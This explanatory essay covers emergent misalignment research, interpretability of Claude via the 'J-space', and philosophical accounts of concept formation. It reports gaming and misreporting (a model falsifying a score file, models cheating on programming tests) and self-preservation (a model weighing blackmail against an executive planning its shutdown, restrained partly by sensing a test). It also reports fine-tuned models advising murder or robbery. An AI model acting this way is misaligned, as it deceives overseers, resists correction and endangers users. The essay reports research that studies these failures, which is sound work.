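Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they compare AI engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour. Engineers know how to train a model but cannot tell from its finished parameters what it will do.

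They add that training shapes a model's aims only indirectly. As AI Frontiers summarises the argument, prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, so evolution gave humans a taste for sugar. People later used their greater control over the world to make sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, rewarding a model for winning people's approval might produce a drive that matches their interests during training but diverges from them once the model has more power.

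One reply is that developers have far more influence than the metaphor of growing an AI suggests. They pause training to check progress, try clever test cases and make changes. Kraus points out that no engineer oversaw evolution in this way. Even people who grow plants have a lot of control over them. A farmer cannot read wheat DNA, but she chooses the seed and knows roughly what will come up.

Training also usually produces roughly the conduct that developers wanted. If it didn't, nobody could sell a chatbot.

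A third reply is that engineers do not need to understand every part of what they build. An engineer who pours a concrete beam doesn't know where each grain of sand lies. She tests samples until they break, and relies on the beam because concrete from the same mix behaves similarly under similar loads. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that billions of unread parameters prove a model is out of control. But it depends on tests predicting what happens in situations that nobody tested, and there is experimental evidence that tests of language models can predict this poorly.

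### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained that she was fed up with her husband, the model suggested having him killed, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*.

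The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A model is misaligned, in this sense, when it acts against people's interests or basic ethical standards, and the misalignment was emergent because it spread far beyond the subject of the training. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. To exclude gibberish, the researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 per cent of answers to a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in the same test, which supports the reply that ordinary training produces roughly the intended behaviour.

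Nobody had specified the new conduct. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the result surprised the researchers, even though they had chosen their 6,000 examples and knew exactly what was in them.

In controls that Betley and colleagues ran, the effect did not arise when models were trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a class (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The second control seemed to show that the apparent intention behind the insecure code mattered, since the code itself was nearly the same in both cases. Later work makes that less certain. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller model, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while those trained on the educational examples gave them 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. In *Conditional misalignment*,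 Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on the educational examples showed the effect if the test questions contained cues from the training.

The broader effect has held up better. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not have this effect, but rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning did. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the effect in four openly available models. Between 17 and 35 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on subtly harmful advice about medicine,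 law or security, compared with under half a per cent after training on sound advice in the same fields.

The striking answers in these experiments came from models that somebody had deliberately altered, not from the chatbots most people use. For that reason, Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, considers the risk to the general public low. He thinks it is higher for organisations that fine-tune models or buy models that others have fine-tuned, because the damage may not show up in typical tests.

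### What might cause it

The leading explanation is that pretraining on human writing enables a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that narrow training on bad examples makes it more likely to imitate bad ones. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second trained model that breaks down the activity inside the first into separate patterns, called features. From 2.1 million features, they selected those that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened them. The feature that affected the misalignment most was one they named "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions suppressed them.

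Vetter and colleagues obtained an even larger effect in one of their four models. Strengthening a single feature made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning had, while strengthening randomly chosen features did almost nothing. They then searched a million web documents for passages that activated such features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same material did. Stories about villains may therefore help to explain where the features come from, but the form of the training examples also matters.

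Nadaf took a model that no one had fine-tuned and had it process the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. When he removed this difference throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the training used something already in the model, but weaker evidence that he had isolated the broad misalignment, because his intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice.

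Researchers disagree about the explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that some attribute the effect to personas, some to the intention that the data imply, and some to the training process itself, and that nobody has tested these accounts against one another under the same conditions. The measurements are also rough, because reported rates depend on the choice of questions, the grading model and the cut-off scores. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data and found that two models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

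If the persona explanation is right, the bad conduct came from material that people put in, as Samuel would have insisted. People chose both the huge collection of human writing and the few thousand examples of faulty code, but nobody chose the conduct that the combination produced.

### Remedies and their side effects

The damage may be harder to repair than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Rao and colleagues got a similar result with only 40 examples of sound financial advice, but the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

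Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is used during the bad training. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad conduct, and leave it out when people use the model. The idea is that the instruction accounts for the bad answers, so training changes the model's behavior less when the instruction is absent. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three datasets.

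Jose and Stastny tried this with reinforcement learning. They gave a model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could earn the reward by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned on unrelated evaluations, one of which gave them an opportunity to frame a colleague. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Another group ran a similar experiment and found no benefit from such instructions.

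Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that portrayed this kind of cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than unprotected models, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over several training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers had chosen the documents and checked that they changed what the model said as intended, but the later training still produced the opposite of what they wanted.

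Dubiński and colleagues found that remedies can hide misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25 per cent, and it was 22.3 per cent even when only 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code. They saw the same pattern after further training on 10,000 good examples, and after inoculation prompting.

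A model can therefore pass tests that lack certain seemingly irrelevant cues, then give misaligned answers when those cues appear. The remedies still often lowered the rate of misaligned answers when the cues were present. A tester who knows about the problem can include such cues, but she has to guess which ones matter unless she can find out by looking inside the model.

### Reading a trained model

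*Interpretability* is the study of what a model's parameters and internal activity do. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new interpretability method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a small change in those numbers would affect the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a characteristic pattern for each word. By comparing the model's activity with these patterns, they can list words that the model is in a position to use but may never write. They call the method the *Jacobian lens* and the activity it picks out the *J-space*.

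In one experiment from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but it showed up in the J-space partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern was part of how Claude reached its answer.

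Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much these patterns affect the model's answers. They prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they tried to substitute a different item by swapping part of the internal pattern. The part that lies in the J-space makes up only about 6 or 7 per cent of an item's pattern, measured by variation. Swapping that part alone brought the substitute into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped all the rest.

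Anthropic's programmers did not design the J-space. It emerged during training, and the company's researchers had to run experiments on their own system to find it. This fits the "grown, not crafted" description well. It also shows that engineers can learn a good deal about something they did not craft.

Researchers can already use some of this knowledge to check a model's conduct. In a pre-release test of Claude Opus 4.6, they asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it typed the false figures, the word "manipulation" appeared in its J-space. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came across information it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words,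 the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good conduct had depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, and the researchers could not have learned this from its answers alone.

Interpretability may also help developers predict the effects of training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before the model's answers did.

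All these methods are incomplete. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a model's activity. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless. Anthropic acknowledges it does not know what determines which concepts enter the J-space. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own models, though Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on an openly available one. An auditor who sees the word "manipulation" in the J-space has good reason to investigate, but the absence of suspicious words does not rule out a harmful tendency that the lens cannot detect.

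## What concept formation is and what would count as reproducing it

Anthropic's researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" inside Claude with the pattern for "ant", and it is natural to describe this as swapping one concept for another. Whether a model's concept of a spider is the same sort of thing as a person's depends on what people's concepts are. Laurence and Margolis (1999) report in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* that specialists disagree a great deal about what kind of thing a concept is, what structure it has and how people acquire it. The replication argument assumes that people form concepts in one way. An engineer trying to reproduce that process would build something different under each of the main accounts.

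### Five accounts of what a chair is

On the classical theory, a child who learns what a chair is acquires a definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, this is a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A chair might be defined as a seat for one person with legs and a back, but a beanbag chair has no legs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), philosophers have found very few definitions that work and none that is uncontroversial. A programmer can easily write down a definition's conditions and have a computer check them, but to form the concept, the machine would have to discover the conditions for itself.

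On the prototype theory, the child learns a set of typical features, and an object is a chair if it has enough of them. The beanbag is a chair, but a poor example of one. This fits experiments in which people rate apples as more typical fruit than plums, and are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* says that people would acquire prototypes by simple statistical association. If so, a machine would need little more than a weighted sum of features like the one in Samuel's checkers program. But the theory has trouble explaining how concepts combine. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the concept of chairs that somebody bought on a Wednesday. Nobody has a prototype for these, yet anyone who knows what chairs and Wednesdays are understands the phrase.

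In exemplar theories, the child remembers particular chairs and compares each new object with them, without forming a summary. Suppose she has seen only equal numbers of nursery chairs with seats 30 centimetres high and bar chairs with seats 74 centimetres high. If her prototype is an average, a seat 52 centimetres high will seem most typical, although she has never seen one. If she relies on remembered examples, a seat of 30 or 74 centimetres will seem more typical. A machine that worked this way would need a large memory and a measure of similarity. The measure is the hard part, because a wooden chair resembles a small table in its material and a beanbag in its use, and something has to determine which resemblance counts.

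Prototypes and remembered examples both explain quick judgements better than careful ones. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. The theory theory explains this by treating a concept as part of a wider theory, in this case a simple biology in which an animal's hidden nature matters more than its looks. A child with a theory of furniture knows that people make chairs to hold a sitter's weight, so she can understand why a cardboard chair on a stage is not really a chair. To match her, a machine would need to represent causes and purposes, including what would happen if somebody sat on it. The main objection is that no two people have exactly the same beliefs about furniture, so it is hard to say how they can share a concept of a chair, or what a machine would have to match.

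Ayn Rand's account starts from perception. Gotthelf's *Ayn Rand's Theory of Concepts* gives the example of a child who notices that some tables are similar to one another and different from nearby chairs. She separates the tables from the chairs (*differentiation*), then unites the tables in a single idea that covers all tables, past, present and future (*integration*). Later she can combine "table", "chair" and "dresser" into "furniture".

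Rand's distinctive claim is that the child forms a concept by omitting measurements. Suppose two chairs have seats 43 and 47 centimetres high, and the table beside them is 75 centimetres high. The chairs differ much less in height from each other than from the table, so the child treats the chairs as the same kind of thing. Her concept requires a chair to have some height within a range but doesn't specify the exact height, and it treats width, weight and other measurements in the same way.

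A computer could store such ranges and widen them when it came across an unusual chair, but this would not satisfy Rand. She held that concepts are built on perception, and Gotthelf explains that she regarded perception as a state of awareness that one cannot analyse in terms of function or information. On her account, a machine would have to be aware of chairs before it could form a concept of them. The contributor to The Harry Binswanger Letter who hopes to improve AI with her theory admits to not having worked out the details.

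Each of these accounts may describe part of what people do. Pluralists think a person uses a prototype of a chair for quick sorting and a theory of chairs for careful reasoning. Some philosophers go further and argue that these structures have so little in common that psychologists should stop talking about concepts. If the pluralists are right, engineers could reproduce one part of human concept formation exactly without reproducing the others.

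### Forming a concept, applying it and using a word

A furniture shop's recorded telephone message may use the word "chair" correctly, but it can't tell a chair from a table. Software that already recognises chairs in photographs can apply a learned concept to new cases. To form a concept, a learner has to gain such an ability.

*Concepts and Artificial Intelligence* (Papert, 1977) describes an early program that did this in a very simple world. Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) taught it what an arch is by showing it structures made of blocks. From the first arch, the program recorded that there were three blocks, two of them supporting the third. Winston then showed it a similar structure in which the two supporting blocks touched each other. The program classified this as an arch, and Winston told it that this was wrong. The program compared the two structures,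 found the difference, and added a rule that the supports must not touch.

The program misclassified the second structure by applying the concept it had, then formed a better one by adding the rule. Winston had supplied the ideas of a block, support and touching, but not the rule that combined them. Papert says the resulting concept differed from a definition in logic because the program could keep revising it and was meant to use it for handling blocks.

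A concept can also be new only to the person forming it, as "chair" is to a child, or new to everyone, as "electron" was when a physicist first thought of it. A machine might form concepts of the first kind but not the second.

### Three senses of replication

People who ask whether a machine can replicate human concept formation may be asking about any of three things:

- *The same performance*: the machine does what people do with concepts, such as sorting new cases and combining ideas, and does it about as well.
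- *The same inner process*: it gets its results by the steps that people go through.
- *The same conscious understanding*: it is aware of what its concepts mean, as a person is.

A pocket calculator matches or beats an accountant at arithmetic. It uses a different process, working with ones and zeros while she relies on tables she learned at school, and there is no reason to think that it understands numbers. But its performance matches hers only within a narrow range, because it can't tell when a problem calls for a sum. Morgan (2018), in *Yesterday’s tomorrow today*, quotes a Stanford report on AI according to which calculators and human brains differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. This is a reasonable way to compare their abilities, but Morgan objects that it ignores what calculators and brains are.

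An aeroplane and a bird both fly, though the bird can land on a twig and the aeroplane can carry 300 people. Any feelings that only the bird has don't affect whether the aeroplane flies. Whether they fly by the same process depends on how closely one looks. Both stay up because air flowing past their wings produces lift, but only the bird flaps. Similarly, a machine and a child might both learn concepts by comparing examples but make the comparison in quite different ways, so somebody has to decide how much detail must match for the processes to count as the same.

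If nobody could ever distinguish a machine's conversation from a person's, the machine would match human performance in conversation, but its inner process would still be unknown. It might simulate a brain, cell by cell, or it might look up each reply in an impossibly large table that lists a good answer to every conversation that could occur. A machine could also reproduce the human process without matching human performance. If it copied every step a child takes in learning what a chair is, but took a century over each step, it would be of no use.

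Philosophers disagree most about whether the perfect imitator would understand what it said. A thought experiment by John Searle is the best-known argument that it might not.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and the rules tell him which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that some of the incoming symbols are questions about a story and that the ones he returns are answers. The rulebook is so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

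His target is a view he calls *strong AI*, according to which a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the narrow version of his argument in this way:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
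3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The first premise spells out what strong AI claims, and the thought experiment supports the second. Searle also offers a general reason for the result. Programs handle symbols according to their form (*syntax*), whereas thoughts are about something and so have meaning (*semantics*). He holds that syntax alone is never enough to produce semantics.

According to the *systems reply*, the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but he is only one part of the system that runs the program. The whole system, which includes the rulebook and his notes, might understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese words, such as the one for hamburger.

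Some of Searle's critics think that there would then be two minds in one head. The philosopher David Cole imagines people outside asking personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not reflect Searle's memories or beliefs. If running the program did create something that understood Chinese, it would be a different person from Searle, so his failure to understand Chinese would not show that this other person did not exist.

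This is a strong objection to the second step of Searle's reasoning, from "I do not understand" to "nothing here understands", but it doesn't show that anything in the room does understand. The main evidence for that is the quality of the answers, and Searle is right that the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

Defenders of the *robot reply* accept that a computer shut up in a room could not know what its symbols mean, but they argue that if it were put in a robot with cameras and limbs, it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one, much as a child does. Searle replies that this gives up the claim that the right program is enough. He adds that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols, which would mean no more to him than the others. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought Searle had shown only that a man passing symbols around is the wrong kind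 of causal link between a word and the world. Fodor thought another kind might be right, but admitted that nobody knew what it was.

Whoever is right, the argument concerns understanding, not performance. Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the room cannot show that a program could never produce such answers. He says he has no objection to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He accepts that a machine could think, because "we are precisely such machines", and that a man-made one might too if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and denies only that running a program is enough to make a machine think.

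The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle, doubts that any machine could pass as a Chinese speaker without using senses and movement. If he is right, that would limit what a program could do in a closed room. But he would need separate evidence for this, as would anyone who claims to prove that machines cannot match human intelligence.

### A program that learned characters from one example

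Searle was writing about programs that answered a few questions about restaurants. A later program came much closer to forming concepts as people do, though only for handwritten characters. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes how it learned a new character from a single picture.

The program represents a character as a short procedure for drawing it. Each procedure specifies some brief pen movements, the strokes that they make up, and where each stroke starts in relation to the others. The program works as follows:

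1. It studies characters from 30 alphabets, together with recordings of how people drew them. From these it learns which movements are common and how much one person's version of a character differs from another's.
2. Given a picture of an unfamiliar character, it proposes various procedures that could have produced it.
3. It scores each procedure by multiplying two probabilities, and keeps those with the highest scores. One is the probability of the procedure itself, judging by the characters it has studied. The other is the probability that this procedure would produce this picture.
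4. To judge whether a second picture shows the same character, it adjusts the best procedures to fit that picture and calculates how well they explain it.
5. To draw the character, it runs a procedure with small random variations, like those of a human hand.

The scoring applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. An example with invented numbers shows why it favours simple explanations. Suppose two ordinary strokes would account for a picture, and that procedure has a prior probability of 0.01. Five odd little strokes would fit the picture more exactly, but their prior probability is only 0.0001. If the two procedures would produce the picture with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, multiplying gives scores of 0.002 and 0.00005. The program therefore treats the two-stroke procedure as 40 times as probable, even though it fits less well.

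Lake and colleagues tested the program against 40 people and several trained neural networks. Each saw one picture of a new character and had to find that character among 20 from the same alphabet.

| | Errors |
|---|---|
| People | 4.5% |
| The character-learning program | 3.3% |
| Neural network designed for learning from one example | 8.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |
| Guessing | 95% |

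Lake and colleagues describe their program's error rate as similar to people's, and the difference is too small to show that the program was better. When they prevented the program from building characters out of several strokes, its error rate rose to 14 per cent, so the way it represented characters mattered.

They also asked judges to tell the program's drawings from people's. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Judges were right 52 per cent of the time when the program and people had drawn new examples of a character, and 49 per cent when both had invented a character to suit an unfamiliar alphabet. When judges watched films of the drawing in progress, they were right 59 per cent of the time. Judges found the program's finished drawings harder to distinguish from people's than the way it drew them.

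This is good evidence that an explicit mechanism can match people's performance at forming one kind of concept. The evidence that it does so in the same way people do is weaker. Lake and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people learn characters partly by working out how to draw them, but they built that approach into their program instead of having the program learn it. They don't claim the program is conscious.

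The program's concepts were also limited. It did not explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines or the fact that the bar across a 7 is optional. Lake and colleagues did not test whether it could use its concepts to plan, explain or communicate, or combine them as people combine "chair" and "Wednesday". They thought that more sophisticated programs of this type might learn concepts such as furniture. Other experiments would have to test how far today's much broader language models form concepts as people do.

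### Which sense each argument needs

Defenders of the programming argument, which has no premise about concepts, often add that machines cannot think as people do. This supports the conclusion that people remain in control only if it means that machines cannot match human performance, for example at noticing and exploiting a gap in a safeguard. If it means only that machines lack conscious understanding, it does not support steps 4 and 5, because foreseeing and stopping a machine depend on what the machine does. Denying that machines share our inner process may even weaken step 4, because people predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which is a poor guide to a machine that works differently.

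Both halves of the replication argument also depend on the performance sense of concept formation. The "if" half is alarming only if a machine that understood how people control it could use that knowledge. Copying the human process would matter if it gave the machine this ability, and consciousness would matter only if the ability required it.

The "only if" half relies on the premise that only something that thinks as people do can escape human control. This is somewhat plausible if "thinks as people do" refers to performance, since a machine that outwits its guards must be at least as good as they are at something. But the reasons people give for doubting that machines can think as people do often concern awareness or understanding, as Rand's and Searle's do. Anyone who uses those reasons to argue that AI is safe has to explain why a machine that speaks perfect Chinese without understanding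 it could not persuade a guard to let it out.

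## How far today's models form concepts as people do

Lake and colleagues' program handled only handwritten characters. Large language models can use the names of almost any object or idea, so researchers can give them the same concept experiments that psychologists give to people. Most of these experiments test performance, and some also provide clues about the inner process, because two learners who use the same process to reach an answer should make similar mistakes along the way. None tests for conscious understanding.

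### The odd one out

In one widely used task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who pairs the suit with the car, perhaps because people make both, picks the flamingo as the odd one out. There is no correct answer, and the third object can change how people see the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that a tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine instead.

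An algorithm can use millions of choices to place objects on a kind of map, where objects that people often pair lie close together. The map has dozens of dimensions, many with an obvious meaning, such as how closely an object is related to animals.

Du and colleagues (2025) made such maps for people, for ChatGPT-3.5, which handles text, and for Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles pictures. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models' 66-dimensional maps strongly resembled the human one. They also matched activity in parts of the human brain that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places.

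The match with brain activity shows that models and people arrange objects in similar ways, but not that they share a process. Different processes can produce the same result, as when one person maps a country by surveying it and another copies the map from an atlas.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 openly available models to find out what makes a model's map of concepts more human-like. The researchers chose 128 everyday objects, including a lion, a banjo and a car, and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The human data were 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made in an earlier study. The two tasks differ, but the researchers checked that they produce comparable maps.

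They then rotated, resized and shifted each model's map to fit the human map as closely as possible, and calculated a score from the mismatch that remained:

alignment = 1 − (remaining squared distance between the maps ÷ total variation in the human map)

A model whose map fits the human one perfectly scores 1, and a model whose map explains nothing about the human one scores 0.

Models trained to follow instructions scored higher than models that only continue texts, and this training predicted alignment better than anything else the researchers measured. Larger models also scored higher, but the number of parameters made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other features, such as how many numbers a model uses to represent each word.

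Two comparisons suggest that a model can do well on this test without being very capable. Some of the open models aligned with people better than GPT-5.4 did, although they score much lower on standard tests of ability. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers and can't answer questions or follow instructions, also aligned notably well. If statistics about words can reproduce a good part of the human map, a model's similar map is only weak evidence that it forms concepts through a human-like process.

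The advantage of instruction training is also hard to interpret. The training may bring a model's concepts closer to people's, as Studdiford and colleagues think, or it may only help the model to answer the question. Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that similarity judgements capture only part of what people know about objects.

Models also fall short of people at predicting individual choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that predictions based on Llama 3-70B, an openly available model, were less accurate than an ideal predictor's would be. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and even an ideal predictor would be right only about 68 per cent of the time, because people disagree with one another.

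### Learning a made-up word

Everyone who does the odd-one-out task already knows what a flamingo is. To see a concept being formed, researchers have to teach a new one. In an experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, people learned invented adjectives such as "wudsy" in the following way:

1. The learner sees a set of one to five objects that vary in size, colour and shape.
2. She picks out the ones that she thinks are wudsy.
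3. She sees the correct answers and moves on to the next set, for up to 25 sets.

Suppose a person learns that a small blue circle is "wudsy" and a large blue circle is not. She may guess that "wudsy" means small. If she then learns that a small green triangle is not wudsy, she has to revise her guess.

Of the experiment's 112 rules, 34 depended only on the object itself, such as "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 could also depend on the rest of the set, such as "the only blue object". *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tested ten language models on the task, with the objects described in words, such as "medium blue rectangle". The table shows how often people and the two best-studied models were right about the last quarter of the objects, when they had seen most of the evidence.

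| | Rules about the object alone | Rules that involve the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

Both models are several generations old, yet they came close to human performance or exceeded it. The researchers then looked for clues about how the models did so.

GPT-4 was asked to state the rule it was using. For rules about the object alone, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3 per cent of the time, so the stated rule was a good guide to its answers. But only 44.1 per cent of its final rules were equivalent to the true one, and none were when the true rule involved the rest of the set. GPT-4 tended to string together descriptions of objects that had been wudsy so far. When the true rule was "one of the smallest", it proposed that wudsy objects were large, or medium triangles, or small rectangles or triangles.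 That rule fitted only 35 per cent of the examples it had seen.

People may do something similar. When Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants to describe their rules, the descriptions were generally much vaguer than the rules the participants seemed to be applying. GPT-4's clumsy rules are therefore not clear evidence that it differs from people.

Loo and colleagues got better evidence by tracking learning from one object to the next. For each object, they compared the proportion of people who called it wudsy with the probability a model gave that answer. If 11 out of 22 people call an object wudsy, a model that learns as people do should give that answer a probability of about one half, even if the examples so far are enough to determine the right answer.

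After the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-7B on some of the human answers, it accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers to lists of objects it had not seen. Although nobody had built logical ideas into Gemma, it did better than the leading symbolic model, which starts with ideas such as "and", "not" and "every" and revises its guesses using Bayes' rule. The comparison was reasonably fair, since researchers had also adjusted the symbolic model's settings to fit human answers.

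Loo and colleagues trained a model to imitate people's answers. When they trained it on the correct labels instead, it became more accurate but accounted for only 57.6 per cent of the variation in human answers, so much of the resemblance came from training on human answers. They infer that a learner who struggles with the same examples as people is probably going through similar guesses in a similar order, but a model might learn to reproduce people's mistakes without making them for the same reasons.

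Twenty rules were left out of the fine-tuning to test whether the model had merely learned tricks for particular rules. It resembled people just as closely on these. The resemblance did not extend to rules about whether a colour was in the majority or the minority, an idea that none of the other rules had used. The fine-tuned model also never learned the rule "same colour as another object", which people did learn. So there is some evidence that models and people learn simple combinations of familiar features by a similar process, but that evidence does not cover every rule that people can learn.

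### What makes a good example of a bird

According to prototype theory, a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of structure inside more than 40 models. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and clothing, from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each item was of its category.

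An algorithm sorted the items into as many groups as people had used, using only the numbers a model assigns to each word. The researchers scored the result on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the numbers that enter a model and about 0.55 for those from the best of its later layers.

Nobody had given the models these categories. In copies of OLMo-7B saved throughout its training, agreement with the human categories rose from nearly zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. The models formed concepts in the sense that they grouped things under general ideas, but this does not require a sophisticated model. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that work much like FastText, did about as well as many of the large models.

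The models matched people much less well within each category. The researchers compared how typical people thought an item was with how close each model placed it to the name of its category. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Layers that were better at separating categories matched people's ratings less well. However, the researchers measured the numbers inside the models, not their answers, so a model might still rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin if asked.

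Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their categories more tightly than people do. They calculate a cost for any way of sorting items into groups:

cost = complexity + spread

The spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that an item's group provides about which item it is. With N items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it is:

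complexity = log₂N − (n₁log₂n₁ + n₂log₂n₂ + …) ÷ N

For example, if eight animals are in two groups of four, the complexity is 3 − (8 + 8) ÷ 8 = 1 bit. Splitting them into four groups of two raises the complexity to 2 bits but probably reduces the spread, because each animal is grouped only with its closest match. Which grouping is better depends on whether the reduction in spread is worth the extra bit.

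The groups derived from the models scored as more efficient than the human categories. Shani and colleagues suggest that people tolerate "inefficient" categories because the extra detail helps them to reason flexibly. But the algorithm that sorted the models' words chooses groups to keep the spread within each one small. People didn't design categories such as furniture for that purpose, so the method gave the models' groups an advantage. The models' low correlations with human ratings of typicality are stronger evidence that they represent categories differently from people.

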